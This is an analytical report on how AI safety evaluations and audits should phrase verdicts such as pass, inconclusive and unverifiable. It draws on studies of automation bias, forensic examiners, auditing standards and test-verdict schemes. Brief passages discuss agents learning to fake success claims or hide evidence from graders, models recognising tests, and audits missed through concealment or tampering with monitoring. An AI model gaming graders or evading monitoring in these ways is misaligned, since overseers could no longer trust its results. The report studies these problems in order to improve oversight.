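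Other studies suggest that showing uncertainty can help people decide better. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing an AI's claims to evidence, cites two laboratory studies in which uncertainty cues reduced over-reliance or helped people catch errors. It also cites one in which token highlights reduced over-reliance but often took up time and did not reliably help people follow the AI when it was right. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), earlier research found that a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust. That trust might be deserved, but a cautious tone is easy to imitate.

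Many people take a tool's suggestion even when its confidence is low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. People who saw the model's leading answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on items the model got right, with no significant gain on items it got wrong. This asymmetry did not appear when people received help with parts of the problem instead of seeing the model's answers.

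### Handing the uncertain cases to people

A tool can also give no verdict on cases where its confidence is low. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of such a tool in the German breast screening programme that covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Its authors include staff of Vara, which makes the tool.

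The AI labeled 57% of examinations as normal and another 1.5% as highly suspicious, but it warned the radiologist about a highly suspicious examination only if the radiologist had first read the images as unsuspicious. It left the remaining 42% or so unlabeled. Two radiologists read every examination whether or not the AI was used, so the unlabeled ones went to people who would have read them anyway.

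| | With AI | Without AI | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalls that found cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjusted figures, which are the study's main result, show 17.6% more cancers detected with the AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and a recall rate that was no worse, within the 10% margin the researchers had set.

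The adjustment was necessary because examinations were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software, which had better features for difficult cases. This left more of the cancers in the group without AI. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and weight the data to compare the same teams of radiologists on examinations with the same AI prediction.

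The weighting passed several checks, including a test in which it correctly found no effect of a placebo. Still, the AI group found more cancers both before and after the adjustment, but the difference in recalls changed direction. The evidence that AI found more cancers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did so without recalling more women. The MASAI trial, which did assign women at random and used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each examination, fits this pattern. It found about 20% more cancers, but recalls rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, according to Eisemann and colleagues.

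Finding more cancers does not necessarily prevent more harm. Of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women in PRAIM, 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous.

The radiologists saw the AI's warning for 2,233 examinations and rejected it slightly more than half the time. The warnings they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Two or three years of follow-up are needed to learn how many of the rejections were mistakes. The "normal" tag may have had more influence than the warning, since radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that had the tag and 67 seconds on the others, though part of that difference must come from the tagged images being easier to read. They still found 20 cancers among the roughly 155,000 examinations in the AI group that the tool had tagged as normal.

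PRAIM compared this tool with no AI, so it can't show whether people decide better with a tool that leaves uncertain cases unlabeled than with one that labels every case. It does show that a tool can leave two in five cases unlabeled without disrupting the work, when there is already a good procedure for those cases.

An AI tool can abstain and tell the user that it has. Developers usually test this design with simulations, which assume that a person who gets no advice will decide as if the AI didn't exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025).

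The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. An AI model scored the likelihood of each cause, and the clinicians chose treatments. Half of them saw all the scores. For the other half, the researchers replaced every wrong score (and a few correct ones) with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the decisions for which the researchers would hide the score.

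| | No AI | AI score shown, usually wrong | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Got treatment without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The drop from 62% to 50% is automation bias. Having the AI abstain recovered only 5 of those 12 points. Unnecessary treatment returned to its normal level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, as many as when the AI misled them.

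Some clinicians may have taken "defers" to mean that the AI had found nothing, much as the doctors in the lung-scan study recorded unclear scans as negative. Yet all the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The displayed scores may also have drawn attention away from the hidden ones. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may treat only the pneumonia. If so, a safety report with four matches and one "unverifiable" could likewise lead readers to concentrate on the matches.

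Every clinician saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The seven-point gap in accuracy between no AI and abstention was not statistically significant, although the rise in untreated conditions was. That rise was 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but only 2 among the 78 who had. Experience with these tools may reduce the problem, though the experienced clinicians also differed in age, sex and training.

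Abstaining can also change how people treat the advice a tool does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input seemed useful, and for two decisions it displayed "No advice available." Both groups got the same kind of advice for the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's choice.

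Among the 115 people who rated their own expertise highest, abstention raised the switching rate from 38% to 53%. Among the other 340, the rate fell from 73% to 68%, but this drop was not significant. Because the second group is much larger, the two changes nearly cancel out in the average for the whole sample.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice wears down people who trust their own judgement, and that abstaining spares them some of the effort. But confident people may instead have grown tired of pointless corrections. On the two decisions where one group got no advice, the AI told the other group to choose a different option that was no better than a good choice they might already have made. People who accept advice don't necessarily decide well, although exploratory results suggest that the self-rated experts also became more accurate.

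A tool that always answers may make people less willing to admit ignorance. In the three studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice said "I don't know" less often. Their answers were more often wrong, yet they felt more confident in them. Paying participants for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer better, but it did not measurably weaken the AI's effect on their willingness to say "I don't know". These results suggest that readers who get a definite verdict will seldom decide for themselves that the evidence was insufficient. Because the advice was usually wrong, the studies don't show that good advice leaves people worse off.

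### From likelihood to missing evidence

The alarm experiments apply most directly to frequent, automated checks. A drift checker that runs on every update to a coding agent is like the alarm in the chemical plant, because its users see many alerts, learn how often they are correct and have other work to do. If most of its alarms are false, dividing them into likely and unlikely drift should reduce wasted reviews. A stricter threshold might help as much if errors have similar consequences for all the checker's users. The experiments apply less directly to system cards, whose readers make one decision over days or weeks and may never find out whether the verdict was right.

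This research also applies fairly well to "inconclusive" verdicts, because they come from a valid comparison. An evaluator who can't tell whether version B asks for permission as often as version A can still report that the change is probably somewhere between a rise of 3 percentage points and a fall of 7, and readers can act on that range as they would on a yellow warning.

"Unverifiable" is harder to put on a graded scale. A yellow light in the chemical plant meant a 29% chance of a fault, and the students had seen that number and practised with the light. Nobody knows what share of AI systems with unverifiable verdicts turn out to be unsafe, so readers have no probability to act on. If a tool displays "unverifiable" in amber, between a green "match" and a red "mismatch", people will probably read it as a medium risk. The experiments with four levels suggest that many would then treat it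 as either green or red. Showing the state of the evidence separately from the level of risk would be safer.

The two abstention experiments are the closest to a test of "unverifiable", but their messages, "The model defers to you" and "No advice available", gave no reason for abstaining. The most useful details an evaluator could add are which record is missing and who could supply it. Clinicians who read "no score for heart failure, because the blood test is missing" might have ordered the test.

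Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving several groups of engineers the same file on a coding agent, with a verdict of "match", "unverifiable", "unverifiable because the logs omit the agent's questions", or no verdict. Some of the agents would have to be faulty so that the researchers could count bad releases as well as needless delays. They should also record how many engineers ask for the missing logs and how many just order more of the same tests.

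## What is the case for keeping a pass verdict?

People who want to keep a pass verdict for AI can accept that tests have limits and still argue that a pass gives people a basis for acting that "match" and "insufficient evidence" do not. Building owners and insurers, for example, act on a lift inspector's pass, and most of them are right to, even though it doesn't prove that the lift will never fail.

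### Somebody has to say yes or no

A company either installs version B of its coding agent or doesn't. If the evaluator reports "inconclusive", a manager who has never read B's logs has to decide, even though the evaluator has spent three weeks reading them. The medical studies suggest that leaving the decision to someone else in this way can go badly, since some doctors recorded unclear lung scans as negative.

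The case for a pass verdict is strongest when the evidence is secret. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to inspect internal documents, training logs and records of decisions, and to interview staff. Outsiders might then get only a summary or a redacted report, which isn't enough for them to repeat the auditor's reasoning. A general description of the evidence is therefore of little use to them unless the auditor also states a conclusion.

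One reply is that the company has more than two options. It can give B to ten programmers for a month, or let B work only on folders with backups. A mistake would also do more harm to some customers than to others, so the same pass verdict could be right for one company and wrong for another.

Another question is how much authority evaluators should have. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss proposed licensed, independent bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. They want lawmakers to decide which systems need checking, and they don't want the verifiers to decide which risks justify intervention. An evaluator with a strong opinion can still leave the verdict at "inconclusive" and give the opinion as advice, for example by recommending that nobody give B access to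 the payroll folder.

Still, defenders of a pass verdict are right that a bare "inconclusive" is not enough for a busy manager. Someone has to decide beforehand what the company will do when it gets that result.

### Buyers can't read every report

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) makes the economic case for independent certification. It starts from George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so won't pay extra for any of them.

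Suppose half the coding agents on sale come from careful developers. A careful agent is worth $100 a month to a buyer and costs $80 to provide. A careless one is worth $50 and costs $40. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $75, the average value. The careful developers lose at least $5 on every sale and leave the market, so only careless agents remain. With a reliable certificate, buyers would pay up to $100 for a careful agent, and the careful developers could stay.

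Investors seem to have the same trouble as buyers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small and records opinions, so it is better evidence that investors feel unable to judge the risks than that careful companies earn more.

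Papakonstantinou and colleagues think more disclosure penalises candid developers. A developer that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of them, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids this risk. A certifier can vouch for a system without publishing that list. This is a real objection to replacing a pass with a long, frank report, at least while the report is voluntary.

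Developers need a standard too, as Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's second biological threshold suggests. Without one, a careful developer can't know when to stop testing.

But a certificate helps only if careless developers usually fail to get it. Suppose 90% of careful agents and 60% of careless ones pass. Then 60% of certified agents are careful, and a certified agent is worth $80 on average, which is what it costs a careful developer to provide one before paying for the audit. As Kaur's calculations showed, a clean result can support a bounded pass for common harms, but systems with rarer harms will often pass the same test.

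Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that tests before release can be misleading. They also worry that companies will treat a minimum standard as the most they need to do. A pass-or-fail certificate could easily encourage that, since a developer that barely meets the standard gets the same certificate as one that far exceeds it. They propose certifying the effects of systems in use instead of test scores. Those effects would be better evidence, but a new model has none on the day of its release, when many buyers and regulators most want to know about it.

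A pass verdict can also make a narrower claim than "safe". Kalkar and colleagues propose that a verifier check whether a system meets specified requirements within a defined *evaluation boundary*, which covers the version, permitted uses, users, connected tools and anything the verifier left out. The finding wouldn't apply to a new version, another setting, or a developer or brand in general. In their example, one model both drafts emails and screens job applicants, and only the screening may need independent verification.

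A finding of this kind is effectively a pass, though it isn't called one, and it is also a match with a stated reference. So the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. They differ mainly over what happens when someone shortens the finding for a sales page.

Insurers are the weakest example for defenders of a pass verdict, because an insurer has to set a price, and "fails in at most 0.6% of tasks like these" is more useful for that than "passed".

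### How much stands behind a pass

Brundage and colleagues propose giving each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish quick checks from deep ones. The levels describe how confident the auditor is in the conclusion.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
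| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new ways of evading checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI (the most capable systems) and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without verifying them. In January 2026 the paper described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible, though it suggested heavy investment might make them possible during 2027. Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are loose.

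The levels address part of the objection to a pass, because they show a reader how thorough the evaluation was. They also separate the quality of the evidence from the size of the risk, as the climate panel's guidance does. But the example conclusion for level 1 is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. A buyer who sees only "audited, level 1" may not know that the evaluation was so short.

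The price of an audit is another difficulty. A careful developer that makes $20 a month on each customer would need 1,250 customers for a year to pay for a $300,000 audit.

Then there is the question of how long a pass lasts. Brundage and colleagues want findings to state the assumptions behind them and to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding, which could happen within days. They would match the checks to the speed of change:

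- Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year.
- A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review.
- Automated monitoring would follow the fastest changes, such as a new configuration or a shift in how the system responds.

Some certificates already have a shorter cycle. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new joint offering that combines an established type of security examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. If a company updates its agent weekly, a quarterly test covers the current version for about one week in thirteen. For the other twelve weeks, the certificate rests on a test of an earlier version, which can't show whether later updates are harmless, though they may well be.

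### The auditors due by 31 December

Demand for verdicts is growing whether or not anyone has agreed on how to word them. Kalkar and colleagues list several new American measures. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. California has created an official designation for verification organisations, but doesn't require any developer to use one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months.

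The nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026. The companies agreed on dates on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each will form an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

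*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the external auditor is to assess whether the company's controls are working. This is narrower than the safety verdict that the phrase "monitor model safety" might suggest. The controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An auditor could truthfully report that every control works as designed even if the company's model is dangerous in some way the controls don't cover.

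The companies must hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards have to exist, so an auditor who starts on 1 January may have no agreed reference to compare the controls with. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may do the work or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. Customers might also mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broad endorsement. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who can offer them, but the accord does lack these definitions.

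### When "inconclusive" is the easy answer

The strongest argument for keeping a pass verdict is that evaluators and developers can use a third outcome to avoid a definite one. An evaluator who reports "inconclusive" offends no client and can never be proved wrong. A developer that expects a mismatch may prefer "unverifiable", and may be able to get that result by keeping poor logs.

Forensic scientists have argued about this for years. When a gun fires, it leaves fine marks on the bullet and the cartridge case. A firearms examiner compares two bullets or two cases under a microscope and reports an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns) or "inconclusive". Items unsuitable for comparison go in a separate category, which is closer to "unverifiable".

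*A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) tested 218 examiners on cartridge cases whose origin the researchers knew.

| Examiner's answer | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,075 | 22 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 |
| Elimination | 4 | 1,421 |
| Total | 1,090 | 2,178 |

The false-positive rate, which matters most to an innocent defendant, depends on what one does with the 735.

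| Treatment of inconclusive answers | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 of 2,178 (1.0%) |
| Leave them out | 22 of 1,443 (1.5%) |
| Count them as errors | 757 of 2,178 (34.8%) |

The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology excluded inconclusive answers in its 2016 report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, and so calculated a rate of one false positive in 66 conclusive answers.

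A later study, *Accuracy of Comparison Decisions by Forensic Firearms Examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023), tested 173 examiners on harder material. When the bullets came from different guns, the examiners made 20 false identifications and 961 eliminations, and answered "inconclusive" 1,861 times. The error rate is 0.7% if inconclusive answers count as correct, 2.0% if they are left out, and 66% if they count as errors.

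Critics say the low figures understate how often examiners make mistakes. Someone who answered "inconclusive" to every comparison would have a perfect record under the first method. Answering "inconclusive" has no consequences in a study, and the participants knew they were in one, so they may have been more cautious than they are in casework. If in real cases they gave a definite answer to the 735 doubtful comparisons and got a tenth of them wrong, the false-positive rate would rise from 1.0% to 4.4%.

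Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that "inconclusive" is a mistake when the marks are clear enough for a decision, and that a definite answer is a mistake when they aren't, even if it happens to be right. This is sensible in principle, but somebody has to decide which marks were clear enough, and a panel of other examiners may share the examiner's habits.

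Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021), however, object in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle* to scoring "inconclusive" as an error at all. Two cartridge cases came from one gun or from two, and "inconclusive" asserts neither, so it can't be false. Examiners also have a practical defence, because some laboratories don't allow an elimination based on fine marks alone, and an examiner there who sees differences has to report "inconclusive". And calling 35% of the answers false positives would suggest that examiners wrongly linked the cases to one gun a third of the time, when they did so in 1% of comparisons.

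Both sides have a point, because the rates measure different things. Of the comparisons between cases from different guns, 1.0% ended in a false identification, while 34.8% did not end in the elimination that would have helped an innocent suspect.

Examiners answered "inconclusive" in 1% of same-gun comparisons and 34% of different-gun ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.03. In this study, the answer was therefore strong evidence that the guns were different, and a jury that took it to mean "could be either" would have missed that. It would be weaker evidence in casework, where damaged samples produce inconclusive answers for matching guns too.

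Tests with planted faults could reveal a similar pattern among AI evaluators. An evaluator that reports "unverifiable" mainly for faulty systems is giving useful information or perhaps avoiding bad news, and outsiders would want to know in either case.

### A grader that may not abstain

Another response is to remove the third outcome. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) does this with Sauron, an automated grader that checks AI agents' work against criteria such as "the agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total".

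In Sauron, an investigator looks for evidence in the record of the agent's actions and in the files and data the agent left behind. A second part checks each of the investigator's claims against its source, and a third accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it. The verdict is "met" or "unmet", and the investigator's instructions include the line "There is no abstention." If the evidence can't settle a criterion, the agent doesn't get credit for it, and Sauron marks the missing evidence and writes a note for a human to review. The same default applies when the search runs out of budget.

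The grader is this strict because developers use such verdicts as rewards in training. If a grader gives credit for an unsupported claim of success, the agent may learn to make convincing claims instead of doing the work. If the grader abstains, the agent might learn to leave as little evidence as possible.

Sauron performed well in two tests. The first used 2,586 criteria from 100 tasks, all labelled by humans. Sauron identified 97% of the criteria that humans had marked unmet, and 94% of its "unmet" verdicts matched the human labels. In the second test, the researchers planted 637 faults. Sauron detected 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching clean records.

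This doesn't show that forced choice would work as well for safety verdicts. The tasks took place in a simulated environment that recorded nearly everything, so the grader could usually find the evidence. Of its 65 disagreements with the human labels, all but three were about how to interpret the criterion, not what the evidence showed. Sanayei and colleagues also counted any abstention by a rival grader as an error, so the comparison could not reward a grader for abstaining when it lacked evidence. They haven't yet used Sauron to train an agent, which would be the real test of the argument against abstaining.

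The default for missing evidence can favour the agent. Some criteria describe bad behaviour, and for these "awarded" means that the behaviour occurred. If the evidence is missing, the criterion isn't awarded, so the agent escapes the penalty. Sauron also treats a formatting rule as satisfied if there was nothing to apply it to. If version B did the same, an agent that never deleted a file would meet the rule about asking first. Zhu and Chang would refuse to score that case, which would be right for a safety verdict.

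Sauron keeps the third outcome in a sense. Its score has only two values, but its record includes a marker that separates "unmet because the agent failed" from "unmet because nobody could tell". That may be the best arrangement when a computer needs a number, provided that someone reads the record.

### Who loses when the evidence runs out

Sauron's rule is a default, a rule for what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In law and regulation, the burden of proof determines the default. Suppose a regulator may block version B if B asks for confirmation at a rate more than five percentage points below version A's.

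| Verdict | The company must prove B is within the margin | The regulator must prove B is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Release | Release |
| Inconclusive or unverifiable | Block | Release |
| Mismatch | Block | Block |

The two systems differ only in the middle row, but that row may contain many AI cases. American regulators use both systems. A company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, while for a dietary supplement the government generally has to prove the product unsafe.

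Scholefield and colleagues describe the same split among writers on AI policy. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. Current tests are poor evidence of danger, since a model that can answer questions about biology can't necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti wants harder tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, as companies do in other high-risk industries. They would ideally like each developer to show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, but they accept that nobody can do this yet and would settle for broader risk assessments.

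The burden of proof also determines who has a reason to look for evidence. Suppose B has become 12 points worse than A. With 200 runs of each version, the comparison would find a mismatch about 60% of the time. With 20 runs of each, it would find one less than 20% of the time and would otherwise nearly always be inconclusive. If the regulator bears the burden and relies on the company's tests, the company can raise its chance of release from about 40% to over 80% by testing less. If the company bears the burden, 20 runs are too few to meet it, so the company will pay for more.

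That is a strong reason to put the burden on the developer, who controls the logs and the model. But it also makes good systems harder to approve, because even a version identical to A would need hundreds of runs to prove it. For harms so rare that no feasible number of tests could rule them out, a strict rule would block every system, including those that would have done a lot of good.

A default can be milder than a ban. The company can keep using A until it has better evidence about B, or release B without permission to delete anything. Anthropic's promise to write sabotage risk reports was one such default, but nobody had set one for Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6.

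### The auditor's disclaimer

Financial auditors can decline to reach a conclusion, and doing so still has consequences. If a company's accounts are sound, the auditor gives a clean opinion. When the auditor can't give one, International Standard on Auditing 705 distinguishes between accounts that are wrong and accounts the auditor couldn't check.

| Reason | Serious but confined | Serious and pervasive |
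|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a disclaimer, an auditor declines to give an opinion on a company's accounts and explains why. This doesn't accuse the company of anything, but American securities regulators generally don't accept accounts with a disclaimer, and many loan agreements require a clean opinion. The auditor doesn't have to penalize the company, because these regulators and lenders have decided in advance that accounts without an opinion aren't good enough.

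The standard also covers managers who restrict what the auditor can see. The auditor asks them to lift the restriction and, if they refuse, tells the people who oversee them. In serious cases the auditor may have to resign.

Brundage and colleagues cite this standard as a precedent for AI. They want auditors to draw *adverse inferences* when a developer refuses access without adequate justification, that is, to treat the refusal as a sign that the hidden evidence is bad. This goes further than the precedent, since a disclaimer leaves open whether the accounts are right. The harsher rule seems fair to a developer that is hiding its logs, and it removes the advantage of hiding them. It would be unfair to a developer whose model recognises tests, because that developer may have handed over everything it has.

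Disclaimers can also stop working as warnings when auditors issue too many of them. By 2024 English councils had a large backlog of unaudited accounts, and the government set a legal deadline to clear it. Auditors who ran out of time disclaimed hundreds of opinions, and ministers asked people not to judge the councils unfairly. The same year, the UK's Comptroller and Auditor General disclaimed an opinion on the accounts of the whole public sector, largely because so many councils had supplied unaudited figures or none. Nobody could treat all those councils as suspect, so for most of them the disclaimer meant little more than that the audit was late. If most AI audits end in "unverifiable", regulators will face the same pressure to approve the systems anyway.

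## What should a verdict report contain?

An auditor's disclaimer of opinion isn't much use if it could mean either that the accounts look suspect or that the auditor ran out of time. Engineers who automate tests have the same problem, and some have added verdicts that record why a test gave no answer.

### Verdict schemes already in use

Telecommunications engineers use the TTCN-3 language to test whether equipment follows a protocol. The standard from ETSI (2021), a European standards body, allows five verdicts: none, pass, inconclusive, fail and error. A test often runs several components at once, each with its own verdict, which starts at none. When a component stops, the test system combines its verdict with the overall one. Fail replaces inconclusive, inconclusive replaces pass, and pass replaces none. A later result can never "improve" an earlier one, according to *setverdict*, a help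 page for a TTCN-3 tool. Error overrides every other verdict, and only the test system can set it, when the test itself breaks down.

In ETSI's *LibCommon VerdictControl*, a library of shared test code, a timeout leads to an "inconclusive" verdict and an error to a "fail". The distinction makes sense because a device that doesn't answer in time may be faulty or may just have a slow connection.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Discovery Certification Protocol, which checks claims that an AI agent found something through its own experiments. Fresh agents get the same starting information but none of the experimental results. If one of them reaches the same score, the verdict is "refuted". The other possible verdicts are "pass", "not evaluated" and "inconclusive". An inconclusive verdict must include a reason, either an incomplete audit or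 statistical uncertainty.

Two of their audits, Yacht and Ionosphere, show why a report should give the reason for an inconclusive verdict. Both passed the main test, because no fresh agent reached the target in 96 attempts, but both were inconclusive on whether truthful feedback had helped the agent. In Yacht, a protected measurement had changed, which left a control test incomplete. In Ionosphere, the control test was complete but too imprecise. Its interval ran from −9.5 to 12.9 percentage points, and the allowed range was −10 to 10. More runs could settle the Ionosphere result, but Yacht first needs an intact record.

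Yacht's estimate of the feedback effect was a second problem. It ranged from −8 to 57 points, and the lower end had to be at least 30. The verdict would have been inconclusive even with a complete record, so an evaluator should list every cause, not just the first.

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that do structural engineering. Each check ends in pass, fail, inapplicable or unavailable. "Inapplicable" means the task never called for the check, and "unavailable" means it did but the result is missing. When writing each task, the researchers decide which checks apply, so nobody can later dismiss a missing result as inapplicable.

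The last scheme separates proving a failure from deciding whether to release. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes an open format for evaluation records that end in a recommendation of PASS, REVIEW or BLOCK. A failure counts as proven only if software or an identified person established it and the record cites something the agent did, such as a tool call. If the only evidence is the opinion of AI judges, the recommendation can be at most REVIEW, even if the judges are unanimous. Some failures, such as an invented clinical fact, may need a judge's interpretation to detect. Bousetouane answers that REVIEW still prevents release until a person decides.

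| Scheme | Category | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| TTCN-3 | None | Treating a component as passed before it has judged anything |
| TTCN-3 | Error | Blaming the equipment for a broken test |
| Discovery Certification Protocol | Inconclusive, with a reason | Ordering more runs when the record is at fault |
| Discovery Certification Protocol | Not evaluated | Assuming that somebody ran an optional test |
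| StructureClaw | Inapplicable | Penalising an agent for a check the task didn't need |
| StructureClaw | Unavailable | Excusing a missing result as irrelevant |
| EIO-Agents | Unproven | Treating a judge's opinion as an established fact |
| EIO-Agents | Review | Having to choose between blocking a release on an opinion and ignoring it |

But EIO-Agents has a gap, because missing evidence alone doesn't prevent a PASS, which is the recommendation whenever none of the listed decisive conditions applies. A company could presumably add a policy rule that makes the recommendation REVIEW when evidence is missing. Bousetouane works for the company that created the format, and no independent group seems to have built its own version yet.

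### How combining verdicts hides missing evidence

Suppose three TTCN-3 components check version B of the coding agent. Two return "pass". The third never receives the log it needs and stops without setting a verdict, so its verdict stays "none". The overall verdict is still "pass", because "pass" overrides "none".

The test's author can't prevent this by starting each component at "inconclusive", because a later pass couldn't override it. The author has to anticipate every way a component might stop early. One of the standard's examples records a fail if a component stops before setting a verdict. TTCN-3 also keeps a written reason for each verdict, but only in the log, where it doesn't affect the overall result.

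Averages can hide even more, including how many verdicts were "unsure". *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) describes tools that break an AI system's answer into statements and ask another model whether each one is correct. Some score "yes" as 1, "unsure" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, then average the scores. Others leave "unsure" out.

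| Ten verdicts | "Unsure" scored as 0.5 | "Unsure" left out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unsure | 0.5 | No score |
| 5 yes, 5 no | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 yes, 6 unsure | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 7 yes, 3 no | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The first two rows have the same average under the first method, although one system is wrong half the time and nothing is known about the other. Meshkov puts the usual pass mark at 0.7 to 0.8, so a system could pass with four confirmed statements and six unsure ones. Leaving out the unsure verdicts would give that system a perfect score.

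Meshkov proposes five levels of correctness and an adjustable average, the power mean, which can give low scores more weight. This may suit partly correct answers, but it wouldn't help with missing ones. If each missing answer is scored 0.5, a system with ten missing answers gets 0.5 under any power mean. With a strict setting (an exponent of one half), a system with five yeses (scored 1) and five noes (scored 0) gets only 0.25, so it would rank below the system nobody could check.

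Bousetouane excludes the evaluator's faults from the score, which is fair to the agent but can mislead readers. In one worked example, an agent scores 96.1 for resisting hallucination (making things up). It failed 2 of the 16 scored claims, and the score excludes another 8 because the evaluator was at fault. If the agent would have failed those 8 too, its total would be 10 failures in 24 claims. The format shows these counts to anyone who asks for an explanation of the score, and the evaluation's release recommendation was BLOCK.

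Qin and colleagues do the opposite and count a missing required result as a failure, and they fail the whole run if any required check fails. Agents with only generic guidance produced a structural model in 87% of runs but met every requirement in 22%, so checking only whether a model existed would have greatly overstated their success. Counting missing results as failures works well for ranking agents, because losing a record can't raise a score. In a verdict on one system, however, it would mean reporting a mismatch when a log had only been lost.

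It is safer to list the required checks beforehand and combine their results using Bhardwaj's rule for test suites, under which a single unresolved check prevents a pass. The evaluator should also publish how many checks ended in each verdict, because readers can't tell from an overall "mismatch", even a correct one, whether some checks could not be completed.

### Ten fields and the reasons for them

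A usable report can fit on one page. It needs ten fields:

- *Claim*: the behaviour the evaluator compared and the kind of test used. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one answer. When the test's creator, SecureBio, asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. "No better on the single-answer test" was true, but "no better at virology" would probably have been false.
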